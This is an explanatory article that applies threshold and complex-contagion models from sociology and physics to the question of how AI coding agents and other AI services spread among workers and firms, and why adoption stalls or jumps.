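# Threshold contagion as a model of how AI services spread and where adoption stalls

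## What would it mean for AI services to spread by threshold contagion?

Threshold contagion is a model of how behaviours and technologies spread, in which a person adopts something only after enough of their contacts have adopted it. For example, a software engineer's employer might offer an AI coding agent, a program that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with little supervision. The engineer ignores the agent when one colleague starts using it. Two months later, five colleagues use it and the engineer tries it too, although the tool and its price haven't changed.

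The engineer is hypothetical, but *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) found that engineers at Microsoft were more likely to try these agents when more of their colleagues already used them. This could be because similar engineers work near each other, rather than because they influence each other.

A tie is a connection through which one person's or organisation's adoption can influence another's, and a person's degree is the number of ties they have. The threshold is the number or share of adopting contacts someone needs before they adopt. If thresholds are shares, well-connected people need more adopting contacts, because five adopters are half the contacts of an engineer with a degree of ten but only a twentieth of the contacts of an engineer with a degree of one hundred.

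Spread begins with a seed, the people who have adopted at the start, such as a pilot team with early licences. Their adoption may push some of their contacts over the threshold, and those contacts may then push others. A cascade is a chain of these adoptions that reaches a large share of the population. A stall is a halt or long pause in adoption while many people who could adopt have not.

The arrangement of ties matters as well as their number. Ties are clustered when a person's contacts tend to be connected to each other, as in a team whose members all review each other's code. A long tie joins people who share few or no other contacts, such as two former classmates who now work in different industries. One long tie can bring news of a tool to a team, but it supplies only one adopting contact, which may not be enough to persuade anyone.

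### Simple and complex contagion

Centola and Macy (2007) address that last difficulty in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*. They distinguish contagions that a single source can pass on, such as a cold or a football score, from those that require contact with several sources. In a simple contagion, each adopting contact has an independent chance of passing on adoption, so one can be enough. In a complex contagion, further adopting contacts make adoption disproportionately more likely. The number of different people matters rather than the number of exposures, so hearing about a coding agent five times from the same enthusiast counts as only one source.

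Centola and Macy worked mainly with strict thresholds, below which adoption is impossible. *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off* (Wan, Riedl and Lazer, 2024) uses a looser rule that is probably closer to how people behave. Each contact has a low chance of causing adoption before the threshold and a higher chance from the threshold onwards. The table uses the paper's example values of 20% and 80%, with a threshold of three contacts and one exposure to each.

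| Rule | One adopting contact | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple contagion (20% per contact) | 20% | 36% | 49% |
| Complex contagion (20% for each of the first two contacts, 80% for the third) | 20% | 36% | 87% |
| Strict threshold of three | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Each figure is one minus the product of the chances that each contact fails. For a simple contagion with chance *p* per contact and *c* contacts, the chance of adoption is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*c*. With three contacts under the complex rule, it is 1 − (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2), or about 87%.

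Under simple contagion, the probability of adoption also rises with every contact, even though nobody needs reinforcement. So if people with more adopting colleagues adopt more often, that is not by itself evidence of complex contagion. Some later contact must add more than an independent chance of adoption would. In the table, the third contact adds 13 percentage points under the simple rule and 51 under the complex one.

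Real differences are likely to be smaller and harder to detect. Wan and colleagues note that studies of peer influence rarely find that reinforcement more than doubles the chance of adoption, but in their example it quadruples the chance. If the third contact had a 40% chance of leading to adoption instead of 80%, the total chance of adoption would be 62%, compared with 49% for the simple contagion.

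### Why people might wait for several adopters

Centola and Macy give four reasons why someone might need more than one of their contacts to adopt something before they do, and some of these reasons fit AI tools better than others.

One is strategic complementarity, where others' adoption raises one's own incentive to adopt. For AI, this depends heavily on the tool. An assistant that drafts emails is useful even to someone whose colleagues don't use it, while an agent that proposes changes to a shared codebase is worth more once colleagues have agreed how to review its work. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) looked for such an effect in a field experiment with Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant, and found that Copilot's effects did not differ significantly between workers with more and fewer licensed close colleagues. This was a weak test because even in the teams with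 the most licences, only 37% of coworkers had access on average. The signs are stronger among firms. Baumann and colleagues found that companies plan more AI investment when they expect more of their domestic peers to invest.

Credibility is a more natural fit. Centola and Macy cite research on doctors who hesitated to adopt medical innovations until they saw colleagues using them. AI agents raise a similar problem, since their reliability on a particular job is hard to judge from a demonstration, and a colleague with the same job is a more credible source than the vendor. In a Gallup survey, 39% of non-users in organisations that provide AI said they did not believe it could assist with their work, compared with 22% of infrequent users. Some of these people might change their minds after seeing several colleagues succeed. Others may be right that AI can't help with their work, however many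 colleagues adopt it.

Legitimacy concerns whether others will approve. A worker may find an AI tool useful but worry that using it looks like cheating or carelessness. That worry should ease as more colleagues use the tool openly. Gallup also found that 43% of non-users were ethically opposed to using AI, compared with 25% of infrequent users. This shows that legitimacy matters, but it fits the threshold model poorly, because someone with a settled moral objection may never use AI, however many colleagues do.

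The last reason is emotional contagion, the way excitement or anger builds in a crowd. Centola and Macy's examples range from acts of cruelty to the formation of philosophical circles. A lively product demonstration might spread a little excitement this way, but emotional contagion seems a poor explanation for decisions about work software.

### Workers, firms and suppliers

AI services reach people through a deployment network, which consists of the workers, firms, suppliers and platforms that put a service into use and the ties between them. The threshold model could apply to workers, firms or suppliers, but evidence about one group does not necessarily apply to the others.

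Workers inside a firm have ties through shared projects, code reviews and reporting lines. The opening case is an example. Workers choose for themselves whether to adopt a tool, but only within limits their employer sets. An engineer without a licence cannot adopt it, however many colleagues recommend it.

Firms also watch other firms. *Epidemic effects in the diffusion of emerging digital technologies* (Dahlke, Beck and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways this might spread AI. A firm may imitate others in its industry or region without any direct contact (mimetic pressure), or it may acquire knowledge through direct links such as research partnerships. Under mimetic pressure, the threshold would be the share of an industry that has adopted AI, while for direct links it would be the number of partners that have.

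The model fits suppliers and platforms least well. *Adoption of AI by Firms* (Czarnitzki, Fernández and Rammer, 2025) distinguishes firms that develop AI in-house from those that acquire it externally. Firms that acquire it externally depend on what their suppliers decide to offer. When a software company adds an AI assistant to a product that its customers already use, thousands of workers gain access on the same day, whether or not any of their contacts has adopted it. Total use could then rise as steeply as in a cascade, without any contagion. Suppliers may also have thresholds, for example if they build a feature only once enough customers or competitors have it, but that process is separate from contagion among users.

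### What counts as adoption

"Adoption" can also mean trial, retention or organisation-wide deployment. Trial is the first use of a tool, and retention is continued use after it. Murphy-Hill and colleagues counted engineers as retained if they used the tool on at least five of the 14 days beginning with their first use. In organisation-wide deployment, the tool becomes part of how the firm works. This is a considerable step for agents, which are AI systems put to work on multi-step tasks with tools and permissions, because somebody has to decide which files an agent may change and who answers for its mistakes.

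According to Yalcinkaya and Bidwell (2026), who reviewed 197 scholarly articles, most firms are still piloting AI tools rather than deploying them at scale. Such a firm would count as an adopter in a survey of any AI use, but Dahlke and colleagues would probably leave it out, because they count only firms whose websites present AI as a core part of their products or processes.

Social influence may work differently at each stage. Five enthusiastic colleagues may be enough to get an engineer to open a tool, but whether the engineer still uses it a month later may depend mostly on whether it helps. A threshold model could therefore explain trial well but deployment poorly.

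### Five assumptions

The simplest threshold model makes five assumptions: everyone has the same threshold, all ties count equally, influence is local, more adopters always encourage further adoption, and adoption is permanent. Modellers know these are simplifications, so what matters is how far the model goes wrong when the assumptions fail.

Equal thresholds are convenient, and Wan and colleagues use them in their main model, but small differences between thresholds can completely change the outcome. In *When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades*, Almirall, Willmott and Cortés (2026) simulated 1,000 firms deciding whether to adopt a digital technology. Cascades occurred in 20% of runs when every firm had the same threshold, and in 99% when thresholds varied more widely around the same average. These percentages are not forecasts, because the simulation was not calibrated to any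 real population of firms. AI agents that choose on someone's behalf may widen the variation further, because *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion* (Feng, Hitz and colleagues, 2025) found lower adoption thresholds in agents built on five language models than in human subjects.

The assumption that all ties carry equal weight is just as doubtful, since an engineer may care much more about what the best programmer on the team uses than about what everyone else uses. Almirall and colleagues compared simulated firms that copy the crowd with firms that copy only neighbours who outperform them. Typical final adoption was about 1% in the first case and 90% in the second. The 90% figure is limited evidence for complex contagion, because each firm had only about four ties and a single successful adopter was often enough to persuade it. When firms needed two successful adopters,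 the cascades disappeared, although they returned when neighbourhoods were larger and more firms adopted at the start. Counting ties one by one may also be a mistake where people decide together, as when a project team takes up a new technology. *Spreading Dynamics on Higher-Order Networks* (Xie, He and colleagues, 2026) reviews models in which the whole group exerts the influence.

Most people who have heard of ChatGPT know that it is popular, whether or not their colleagues use it. Their decision to adopt it may therefore depend on the total number of adopters in the population, an effect called macro-level reinforcement, as well as on local influence from their own contacts. If a model includes only local influence, researchers may mistake a response to general popularity for a response to colleagues.

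Additional adopters can also discourage adoption. Wan and colleagues give the example of a rumour, which is less fun to spread once everybody knows it. With AI, a firm might see less advantage in a tool that all its rivals have, or a worker might not bother to learn to use an agent that a colleague is happy to run for the whole team. Some adopters are also disappointed, but the basic model counts a colleague who complains about a tool every day the same as one who praises it.

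Finally, people and firms can stop using an AI service. Soon after the period that Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied, Microsoft announced that it would end most engineers' licences for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and move them to its own product. That decision did not depend on any engineer's threshold. But going back to working without AI may be harder than switching tools. In the theoretical model of *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026), people who give up AI need time to regain their old skills. As AI spreads in the model, these people make up a larger share of the remaining non-users, so working without AI looks less productive, which pushes them back towards using it.

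### A model borrowed from physics

Some versions of the theory predict that total adoption jumps at a critical point but still scales near that point as it would in a gradual transition. Statistical physicists call this a mixed-order or hybrid transition. *Exact Scaling Theory of Social Tipping Phenomena in Finite Populations* (2026) connects the jump in a threshold cascade with similar jumps in the physics of random and interdependent networks. The idea that AI adoption behaves this way is a hypothesis.

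Even the closest study so far has only a thin link to AI services. In *Network localization governs social contagion dynamics with macro-level reinforcement*, Xue, Yang and colleagues (2025) mention AI tools as one example of things that spread partly because they are already popular. They took the connections from 74 real-world networks but simulated the adoptions.

No study appears to have fitted the mixed-order model to data on AI adoption. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter*, found only a limited number of formal or quantitative diffusion models specific to AI, including studies of patents, one American university and one financial company. Another study on their list, by Dahlke and colleagues, comes closest to an empirical test. It used 2022 data on 380,805 firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and treated hyperlinks between company websites as ties. Dahlke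 and colleagues found that AI adoption was associated with exposure to AI knowledge in a firm's surroundings and through its direct links. This doesn't establish that exposure caused adoption, and they did not estimate a threshold.

Other work fits curves to total use. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) tracks weekly active users of a document-analysis tool among 1,200 workers at one large company over 18 months. A curve with two components fitted much better than the Bass model, a standard formula in which adoption speeds up as the number of past adopters grows. Neither model includes a network or a threshold. Even a perfect fit would not show whether the tool spread by simple or complex contagion, because, as Centola and Macy point out, both can produce the same S-shaped curve. Telling them apart requires data on who is connected to whom and when each person adopted.

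## What starts a threshold cascade, and what stops it?

Threshold models also predict where adoption will stop. The simplest predictions are for a crowd in which everyone can see everyone else.

### A crowd of 100

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people in a square who might start a riot. Each person's threshold is the number of others who must be rioting before the benefits of joining exceed the drawbacks for that person. The drawbacks shrink as the riot grows because each rioter is less likely to be arrested. Granovetter meant the model to cover other yes-or-no decisions too, including whether to adopt an innovation.

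Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 99, with one person at each threshold. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window. The person with a threshold of 1 then joins, followed by the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 people are rioting.

If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody would join a single rioter. The number of rioters would fall from 100 to one, even though the average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51.

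The people in the two crowds are almost identical, but newspapers would probably blame the first event on a radical crowd and the second on one troublemaker among respectable citizens. It is easy to make the same mistake about technology. If one department takes up an AI agent and another ignores it, the second may be no more sceptical than the first.

If *r*(*t*) is the share of people who have joined by step *t*, and *F*(*x*) is the share whose threshold is *x* or less, then *r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)). For example, if 60% have joined, everyone with a threshold of 60% or less will have joined by the next step. Spread stops at the first level where *F*(*r*) = *r*, because everyone with a threshold at or below that level has already joined. In the altered crowd, this happens at 1%.

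Less artificial crowds can be just as sensitive. Granovetter also gave 100 people normally distributed thresholds with an average of 25 and varied the standard deviation. The riot ended with six people or fewer at standard deviations up to about 12.2, but reached nearly all 100 just above that value. A wider distribution gives more people low thresholds, and at the critical value there are just enough of them for the riot to spread from the few who start it to the many with thresholds near 25.

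Chance also matters when groups are small. Granovetter considered crowds of 100 drawn at random from a city where thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 99%. About half of these crowds would end with no rioters or only one, because they happened to lack anyone with a threshold of 0 or 1. By the same logic, pilots of an AI tool in similar teams could have very different results merely because of who was in each team.

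Real people don't follow their thresholds this exactly, so a single missing step is probably less of an obstacle. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in individual behaviour makes collective outcomes less sensitive to small changes in the distribution of thresholds. In the altered crowd, the riot would resume if either of the people with a threshold of 2 joined slightly early. Randomness would be less likely to carry a riot across a wide gap in thresholds.

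### Too few ties and too many

Most people do not see everyone else's choices, so *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) puts people in a network where each responds only to their own contacts. A person adopts once the share of their contacts who have adopted reaches their threshold, and adoption is permanent.

Watts began with a seed that is tiny compared with the population, often a single person. If ties are sparse and random, almost nobody has two contacts in such a seed, so the first to follow must be people whom one adopting contact can convert. Watts called them vulnerable. For someone with *k* ties, one contact is 1/*k* of the total, so that person is vulnerable if their threshold is no higher than 1/*k*.

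With a threshold of 0.18, a person with five ties is vulnerable because one contact is 20% of the total, but a person with six ties is not, because one contact is only about 17%. *Institutional Harm through Threshold Cascades* (2026) generalizes this starting condition to ties that can differ in weight. A single seed starts no cascade if its weight in every other person's decision is below that person's threshold.

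Having some vulnerable people is not enough, since they also need ties to each other. To see when a chain can keep going, follow a random tie from an adopter to one of their contacts. People with many ties are at the end of more of them, so the chance that this contact has *k* ties is *k p*ₖ/*z*, where *p*ₖ is the share of the population with *k* ties and *z* is the average degree. If the contact is vulnerable, they adopt and expose *k* − 1 further people. The average number of onward ties is therefore

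Σ *k*(*k* − 1) *ρ*ₖ *p*ₖ / *z*,

where *ρ*ₖ is the share of people with *k* ties who are vulnerable. If this number is above one, the chain can grow, much as an epidemic grows when each case causes more than one new case. This is Watts's cascade condition. The table applies it to random networks in which everyone has a threshold of 0.18.

| Average ties per person | Share of contacts who are vulnerable | Onward ties per contact | Can a tiny seed start a cascade? |
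|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 99% | 0.98 | No |
| 3 | 82% | 1.94 | Yes |
| 5 | 44% | 1.33 | Yes |
| 8 | 10% | 0.34 | No |

Cascades are possible when the average degree is between about 1.02 and 5.76, a range known as the cascade window. Below this range, almost everyone is vulnerable, but adoption cannot spread between the network's small, separate groups. Above it, nearly everyone is connected, but most people have so many contacts that one adopter is too small a share of them to make the person adopt.

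People who are not vulnerable can still adopt later, because they may have two or three adopting contacts once adoption has spread through the connected vulnerable people. In Watts's simulations, a cascade that got this far usually spread through the whole connected network.

Near the upper edge of the window, such cascades are rare and very large. In simulations with 1,000 people, Watts tried 1,000 random seeds at an average degree of 6.14, slightly above the calculated edge because the network was finite. Only one set off a global cascade, and nothing obvious distinguished it beforehand from the rest. A run of failed pilots would therefore be weak evidence that the next one must fail too.

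In *Complex Contagions and hybrid phase transitions in unclustered and clustered random networks*, Miller (2015) later derived Watts's condition for random networks of this kind but found that it does not hold in general when ties are clustered.

### How large the seed must be

A larger seed can start a cascade even outside Watts's window, because some people will then have several contacts in the seed. Singh, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2013) simulated this in *Threshold-limited spreading in social networks with multiple initiators*, for populations in which everyone has the same threshold. For any threshold below 100%, they found a critical seed size below which adoption stayed local and above which a large cascade appeared abruptly. If everyone has ties to everyone else, the critical seed size equals the threshold, so a threshold of 18% requires a seed of 18% of the population.

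Singh and colleagues found that the required seed was smallest when they picked the people with the most ties. These people influence many others and are the hardest to convert, so it helps to include them as initial adopters.

A small change in the size of the seed can decide whether a cascade succeeds. In the simulations in *A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009), a seed that was too small typically had to grow by no more than about 10% to become large enough. If a seed of 100 people sometimes succeeded, adding or removing about ten people would cover most of the range between reliable failure and reliable success.

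Early figures may not reveal which side of that line a seed is on. Miller simulated networks in which people had two, four or six ties and adopted once half their contacts had. When the seed was too small, adoption rose a little, levelled off and halted. When it was slightly larger, adoption also began to level off, but by then many people were close to their thresholds and a second wave followed. A plateau can therefore be either the end of the process or a pause before most of the growth. (The jump in final adoption at the critical seed size also comes with square-root scaling, a sign of a mixed-order transition.)

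The seed may also have more than one critical size. In *Influence of initiators on the tipping point in the extended Watts model* (2024), people with direct ties to the seed have different thresholds from everyone else. With a gap between the two thresholds, final adoption jumped at two separate points as the seed grew. Something similar could happen with an AI tool if the pilot team's immediate colleagues were easier to persuade because they could get help in person. A moderately sized pilot team might then win over those colleagues without adoption spreading further.

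### Groups that keep adoption out

Even a very large seed may fail to reach some groups. Morris (2000), in *Contagion*, showed why with a model in which thresholds come from strategic complementarity. Suppose two colleagues each gain 1 if both keep their old way of working, 4 if both use a new agent, and nothing if they differ. Someone who must use one method with all their contacts does at least as well with the agent once a fifth of those contacts use it, so their threshold is 20%. The threshold would fall if the agent were better and rise if the existing method were.

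Morris defined a group's cohesion as the smallest share of ties that any member has inside the group. If one member has 80% of their ties inside the group and everyone else has more, the group's cohesion is 80%. Suppose nobody in the group has adopted and everyone's threshold is *q*. If cohesion is greater than 1 − *q*, outside contacts make up less than *q* of each member's ties, so nobody in the group will adopt even if everyone outside it does.

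At the same threshold of 0.18, a team of six in which each person has ties to the five others and to one outsider has a cohesion of 5/6, or 83%, just above the 82% needed to block spread. Even when all the outsiders have adopted, each member has only one adopter among six contacts, or 17%, so no one on the team adopts. A team of five with the same arrangement has a cohesion of 80%. Once the outsiders have adopted, each member has one adopter among five contacts, or 20%, so everyone adopts.

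The team of six would also adopt if one member gained a second outside contact who had adopted. That person would see two adopters among seven contacts (29%) and adopt. Each teammate would then have two adopters among six contacts, their own outside contact and this colleague, and would adopt too. Persuading one member directly, for example through training, would have the same effect. Even a thousand more adopters elsewhere in the company would make no difference if none of them were in contact with the team.

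People in the blocked team have the same threshold as people outside it and differ only in whom they pay attention to, so adoption can stall there even if none of them dislikes the technology.

Morris also proved a converse for infinite populations. If no finite seed can spread adoption to everyone, cohesive groups of this kind must be blocking it. The highest threshold that allows such spread depends on the network. It is 1/2 when people stand in a line and watch their two neighbours, 1/4 on a square grid, and 1/6 in a hierarchy where every manager has five subordinates.

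No network has a value above 1/2. If everyone needs more than half their contacts to adopt first, each new adopter reduces the number of ties between adopters and non-adopters. A finite seed starts with a finite number of these ties, so the spread must eventually stop. In a finite population, Singh and colleagues found that a cascade can still occur above this limit if the seed is a large enough share of the total.

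Slightly less cohesive groups may delay adoption instead of blocking it. Singh and colleagues also ran their model on a friendship network of 921 high-school students that contained two communities of roughly equal size. In some runs, the cascade spread through one community while the other resisted, and became global only later, so total adoption rose in steps. These steps disappeared in randomised versions of the network, which had no communities. Close-knit groups' internal ties also speed up adoption once it gets inside, so such groups could either help or hinder reinforced adoption overall.

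### When thresholds vary

So far, everyone in these networks has had the same threshold. When Watts let thresholds vary around the same average, cascades became possible over a wider range of networks. People with low thresholds can be both vulnerable and well connected, which makes them ideal early adopters. Variation in the number of contacts had the opposite effect, since people who are vulnerable only because they have few contacts can pass adoption on to only a few others.

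Enough variation in thresholds can remove the tipping point. Karampourniotis, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Heterogeneous Thresholds on Social Contagion with Multiple Initiators*, found that as thresholds became more varied, the critical seed size first fell and then disappeared, leaving final adoption to rise smoothly with seed size. Under their formula for thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1, seeds of 1%, 5% and 10% in a random network with an average of ten ties per member lead to final adoption of about 10%, 38% and 57%, with each additional seed member adding less than the one before.

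In such a population, if adoption halts at 38%, pushing it slightly higher would not set off a cascade. More variation in thresholds does not always help adoption spread. Karampourniotis and colleagues found that when the seed was already large, more variation could reduce final adoption because it created more people who were very hard to persuade.

The spread of adoption also depends on whether easily persuaded people can reach each other. *Dynamics of social contagions with heterogeneous adoption thresholds* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2015) models a population in which some people need to hear from only one adopter and the rest from several. When the seed is tiny, wide adoption requires the first group to form a connected cluster across the network. If everyone has ten ties, that group must make up more than a ninth of the population, because each member reached through one tie has nine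 others, and on average more than one of these must lead to another easily persuaded person. As Wang and colleagues made it easier for adopters to pass information on, adoption in some conditions grew gradually among the easily persuaded and then jumped when the others followed.

### People who never adopt

Some people, perhaps including those with a settled moral objection to AI, will never adopt it, however many of their contacts do. Modellers call them immune. Ruan, Iñiguez and colleagues (2015) point out in *Kinetics of social contagion* that immune people hinder spread both by never passing adoption on and by still counting as non-adopters among their friends' contacts.

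In Watts's condition, immunity multiplies the number of onward ties by 1 − *r*, where *r* is the immune share. With a threshold of 0.18 and no immunity, the number of onward ties peaks at about 1.94, when people have about three ties on average. Once *r* exceeds about 48.5%, even the peak falls below one, so a tiny seed can't start a cascade in a random network at any average degree.

Ruan and colleagues then added a small, steady flow of people who adopt spontaneously, perhaps because of advertising. Everyone who is not immune then adopts eventually, but the pace depends on how many people are immune. The simulations used an average of seven ties per person and a threshold of 0.2. When less than about 70% of people were immune, adoption accelerated and then slowed, in an S-shape. Above that level, adoption was fastest at the start and slowed from then on, because spontaneous adopters drove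 most of the spread. The people who could adopt still formed a connected network until about 86% were immune, so a broken network did not cause the first slowdown.

The best evidence on immunity comes from Skype, the internet phone service. In *Local cascades induced global contagion*, Karsai, Iñiguez and colleagues (2016) followed purchases of Skype calling credit for 89 months from 2004. They had the contact network of about 510 million registered users and the date of each buyer's first payment. They defined each buyer's threshold as the share of contacts who had already bought credit. The average threshold was 19%, and users had an average of 8.56 contacts. Although the average threshold was fairly low, the paid service reached less than 6% of active Skype users in seven years.

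After an initial period, people with no adopting contacts took up the service at a roughly constant rate and set off small local chains of adoption. Overall growth accelerated because of people who adopted after two or more of their contacts had. These people also joined the local chains into one large cluster. In Watts's model, by contrast, adoption spreads from one seed through a chain of vulnerable people.

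Karsai and colleagues put the observed ties, thresholds and rate of spontaneous adoption into a model and found that it best matched the size of the real cluster when 73% of people were immune. In their simulations, adoption was rapid when less than 60% of people were immune and much slower between 60% and 80%. At about 90%, adopters remained in scattered fragments. With 73% immune, the model also reproduced the maximum speed of adoption and the length of the local chains, neither of which the researchers had used to choose that figure.

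This is good evidence that a model with immune people can describe a slow, incomplete spread, but weaker evidence that 73% of Skype users would never have paid. The model cannot distinguish someone with no interest from someone who would have bought credit at half the price. The thresholds are also uncertain, because they come only from people who adopted, and someone who paid after five contacts had done so may have needed only two, or none. The contact network combined ties from the whole period, so some may have formed after the purchase they supposedly influenced.

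### How to recognise each stall

Total adoption levels off in much the same way in every stall, but data on individuals can reveal more. In *Distinguishing mechanisms of social contagion from local network view*, Andres, Ódor and colleagues used the adoption times of people and their contacts in simulated random networks to classify adoptions as simple, threshold-driven or spontaneous. Their method was right 87% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The test assumed the strength of each person's response was known, which it rarely is in practice.

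A flat total can also hide people who leave as fast as others join. For this reason, *Complex contagion process in spreading of online innovation* (2014), an earlier study of Skype, recorded the last activity on each account as well as its registration. With data on ties, adoption dates and departures, an observer could look for these signs:

- When the seed is too small, adoption reaches some direct contacts of the first adopters, and perhaps their contacts, then fades. Many of those nearby are just short of their thresholds. A moderately larger seed produces a far larger result.
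- When a step is missing from the thresholds, similar groups stop at very different levels for no visible reason. In a stalled group, nobody's threshold matches the current number of adopters, and one or two more adopters set off a long chain.
- When a cohesive group blocks spread, adoption is high on one side of a social boundary and close to zero on the other. Further growth outside changes nothing, but a few adopters placed inside the group can convert the rest.
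- When people have too many non-adopting contacts, those with few ties adopt and those with many hold out, even if both have the same number of adopting contacts. The holdouts adopt once the share of their contacts who have adopted rises.
- When many people are immune, some do not adopt even after nearly all their contacts have. Growth slows to a trickle of spontaneous adopters, and a larger seed raises the total without persuading the holdouts.

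## When does adoption jump instead of growing gradually?

A company can't rerun the launch of an AI tool, but researchers can simulate the launch many times in a model, each time with a slightly larger pilot team, and count the users once adoption stops spreading. Final adoption might rise a little with each increase in the pilot team, or it might jump from a third of the staff to all of them between one simulated launch and the next.

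Physicists distinguish three patterns. In a continuous transition, final adoption changes course at a critical point without jumping, for example by starting to rise from zero. In a discontinuous, or first-order, transition, it jumps at the critical point, and nothing unusual happens to it just before. In a mixed-order transition, it also jumps, but on one side of the jump it changes faster and faster as the critical point gets closer. *Recent Progress on Hybrid Percolation Transitions* (Cho and Kahng, 2026) describes this as a fixed jump plus a term that grows as a power of the distance from the critical point. In threshold models, that term usually grows as the square root of the distance.

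A jump here means a sudden change in where adoption ends up as conditions change, not fast growth over time. Under simple contagion, user numbers can rise steeply from month to month even though the final level of adoption changes continuously with conditions. A jump in the final level can take a long time to play out.

Thresholds do not guarantee a jump, as Karampourniotis and colleagues found for populations with very varied thresholds. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2026), in *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population*, let Granovetter's crowd start with a seed of any size. Their formulas cover a crowd in which the share of people outside the seed with a threshold of *x* or less is *x*². If the seed is a share *s* of the crowd, adoption stops at a share *r*, where *r* = *s* + (1 − *s*)*r*². For seeds of up to half the crowd, this gives *r* = *s*/(1 − *s*), so final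 adoption rises without a jump as the seed grows, even though everyone outside the seed adopts only after their threshold is reached. A seed of 10% leads to final adoption of 11%, a seed of 25% to 33%, a seed of 40% to 67%, and a seed of 50% to everyone.

### A network in which everyone has four ties

A jump appears in a very large random network where everyone has four ties and adopts once two contacts have. One adopting contact is never enough, so a tiny seed does not spread. Miller used this case to show how mixed-order transitions arise.

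Suppose the seed is a randomly chosen share *s* of the population, and let *q* be the chance that a given contact of yours has adopted without any influence from you. The contact may belong to the seed, which has probability *s*. Otherwise, at least two of the contact's three other contacts must have adopted. The chance of exactly two is 3*q*²(1 − *q*) and the chance of all three is *q*³, which add up to 3*q*² − 2*q*³. Therefore

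*q* = *s* + (1 − *s*)(3*q*² − 2*q*³).

One solution is always *q* = 1, where everyone has adopted. Dividing it out leaves 2*q*² − *q* + *s*/(1 − *s*) = 0. Adoption starts low and climbs, so it stops at the smaller root of this equation:

*q* = [1 − √(1 − 8*s*/(1 − *s*))]/4.

When *s* exceeds 1/9, or about 11.1%, the number under the square root is negative, so the low solution no longer exists and adoption climbs to *q* = 1.

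Someone outside the seed adopts if at least two of their four contacts have adopted, which happens with probability 6*q*² − 8*q*³ + 3*q*⁴. Final adoption is therefore *s* + (1 − *s*)(6*q*² − 8*q*³ + 3*q*⁴).

| Seed | Chance that a contact has adopted (*q*) | Final adoption | Percentage points below the critical level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.0% | 6.9% | 27.5 |
| 8% | 11.2% | 13.9% | 20.4 |
| 10% | 16.7% | 21.9% | 12.5 |
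| 11% | 22.4% | 30.4% | 4.0 |
| 11.1% (exactly 1/9) | 25.0% | 34.4% | 0 |
| Just above 1/9 | 100% | Everyone | – |

Final adoption jumps from 34.4% to everyone at the critical seed. The rows above the jump show a square-root pattern. A seed of 10% is 1.11 percentage points below the critical seed, and final adoption falls 12.5 points short of 34.4%. A seed of 11% is ten times closer, at 0.11 points below, and the shortfall is 4.0 points. That is smaller by a factor of about 3.1, close to the square root of ten. Each increase in the seed therefore adds more to final adoption near the critical point. Going from 5% to 6% adds about two points, while going from 10% to 11% adds 8.5.

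The jump and the square root both occur because two solutions of the equation meet and disappear. At a seed of 10%, adoption stops at *q* = 1/6, but the equation has another solution at *q* = 1/3, which acts as a barrier. If something pushed *q* above 1/3, adoption would continue until everyone had adopted. As the seed grows, the stopping point rises and the barrier falls until they meet at *q* = 1/4 and disappear. Miller showed that the stopping point generally follows a square root when two solutions meet in this way.

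Adoption can also be described by who holds out, and *On percolation in random graphs with given vertex degrees* (2008) sets out an exact correspondence between the two descriptions for networks where everyone has the same number of ties. In the four-tie network, the people who never adopt are those who belong to a group outside the seed in which each member has at least three contacts within the group. Each of them therefore has at most one adopting contact, too few for them to adopt. At the critical seed, this group still contains 65.6% of the population. Just above it, the whole group eventually adopts, because each person who adopts leaves their contacts with one fewer holdout contact, which can take them below three.

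This is similar to Morris's cohesive groups, but a random network has no teams or departments. The holdouts are scattered across the population, and an organisation chart would not show what keeps them from adopting.

A jump in adoption doesn't always reach everyone. In another of Miller's examples, people have two, four or six ties, and each adopts only after two contacts have. People with only two ties must wait for both contacts, so some of them remain non-adopters after the jump.

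Ishikawa and Fontanari obtained the same four-tie equation for a crowd without a network, whose thresholds cluster symmetrically around 50%. In that crowd, *q* is the share of adopters, so final adoption jumps from 25% to 100% at the same critical seed of 1/9. Few people have thresholds near 100%, so few reluctant people remain once those with middling thresholds have joined. In the crowd with the *x*² rule, thresholds become more common towards 100%, so many reluctant people still have to be persuaded late in the spread. Ishikawa and Fontanari found that if thresholds are concentrated even more strongly near 100%, final adoption rises smoothly with the seed and never reaches everyone.

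### The plateau before the jump

A seed slightly above the critical size leads to full adoption, but slowly. Suppose the seed in the four-tie network is 12%, and in each round everyone checks their contacts and adopts if at least two have adopted. Adoption reaches 29% after five rounds, 35% after ten, 41% after 15, 50% after 20, 70% after 25 and almost 100% after 30. Growth slows to about one percentage point per round around the tenth round, then speeds up to eight by the 27th.

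With a seed of 11.2%, ten times closer to the critical size, the process takes about 100 rounds. The duration grows in proportion to one divided by the square root of the seed's distance from the critical size.

The reason is that near the critical point each adoption triggers about one more. Consider a person who has just seen one of their contacts adopt. That exposure makes them adopt if they are outside the seed and exactly one of two other contacts has already adopted. At the critical point, the chance of that is (8/9) × 2 × (1/4) × (3/4), or one third. If they adopt, three further people see it, so each exposure leads on average to one further exposure, and the chain continues without speeding up or dying out.

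Physicists have found similar plateaus in materials. Korbel, Havlin and Thurner (2025), in *Microscopic origin of abrupt mixed-order phase transitions*, simulated three versions of the Ising model, a standard model that treats a magnet as many tiny magnets pointing up or down. They added another kind of interaction to each version. Small changes spread through the system during a long plateau and accumulated until they caused an abrupt transition.

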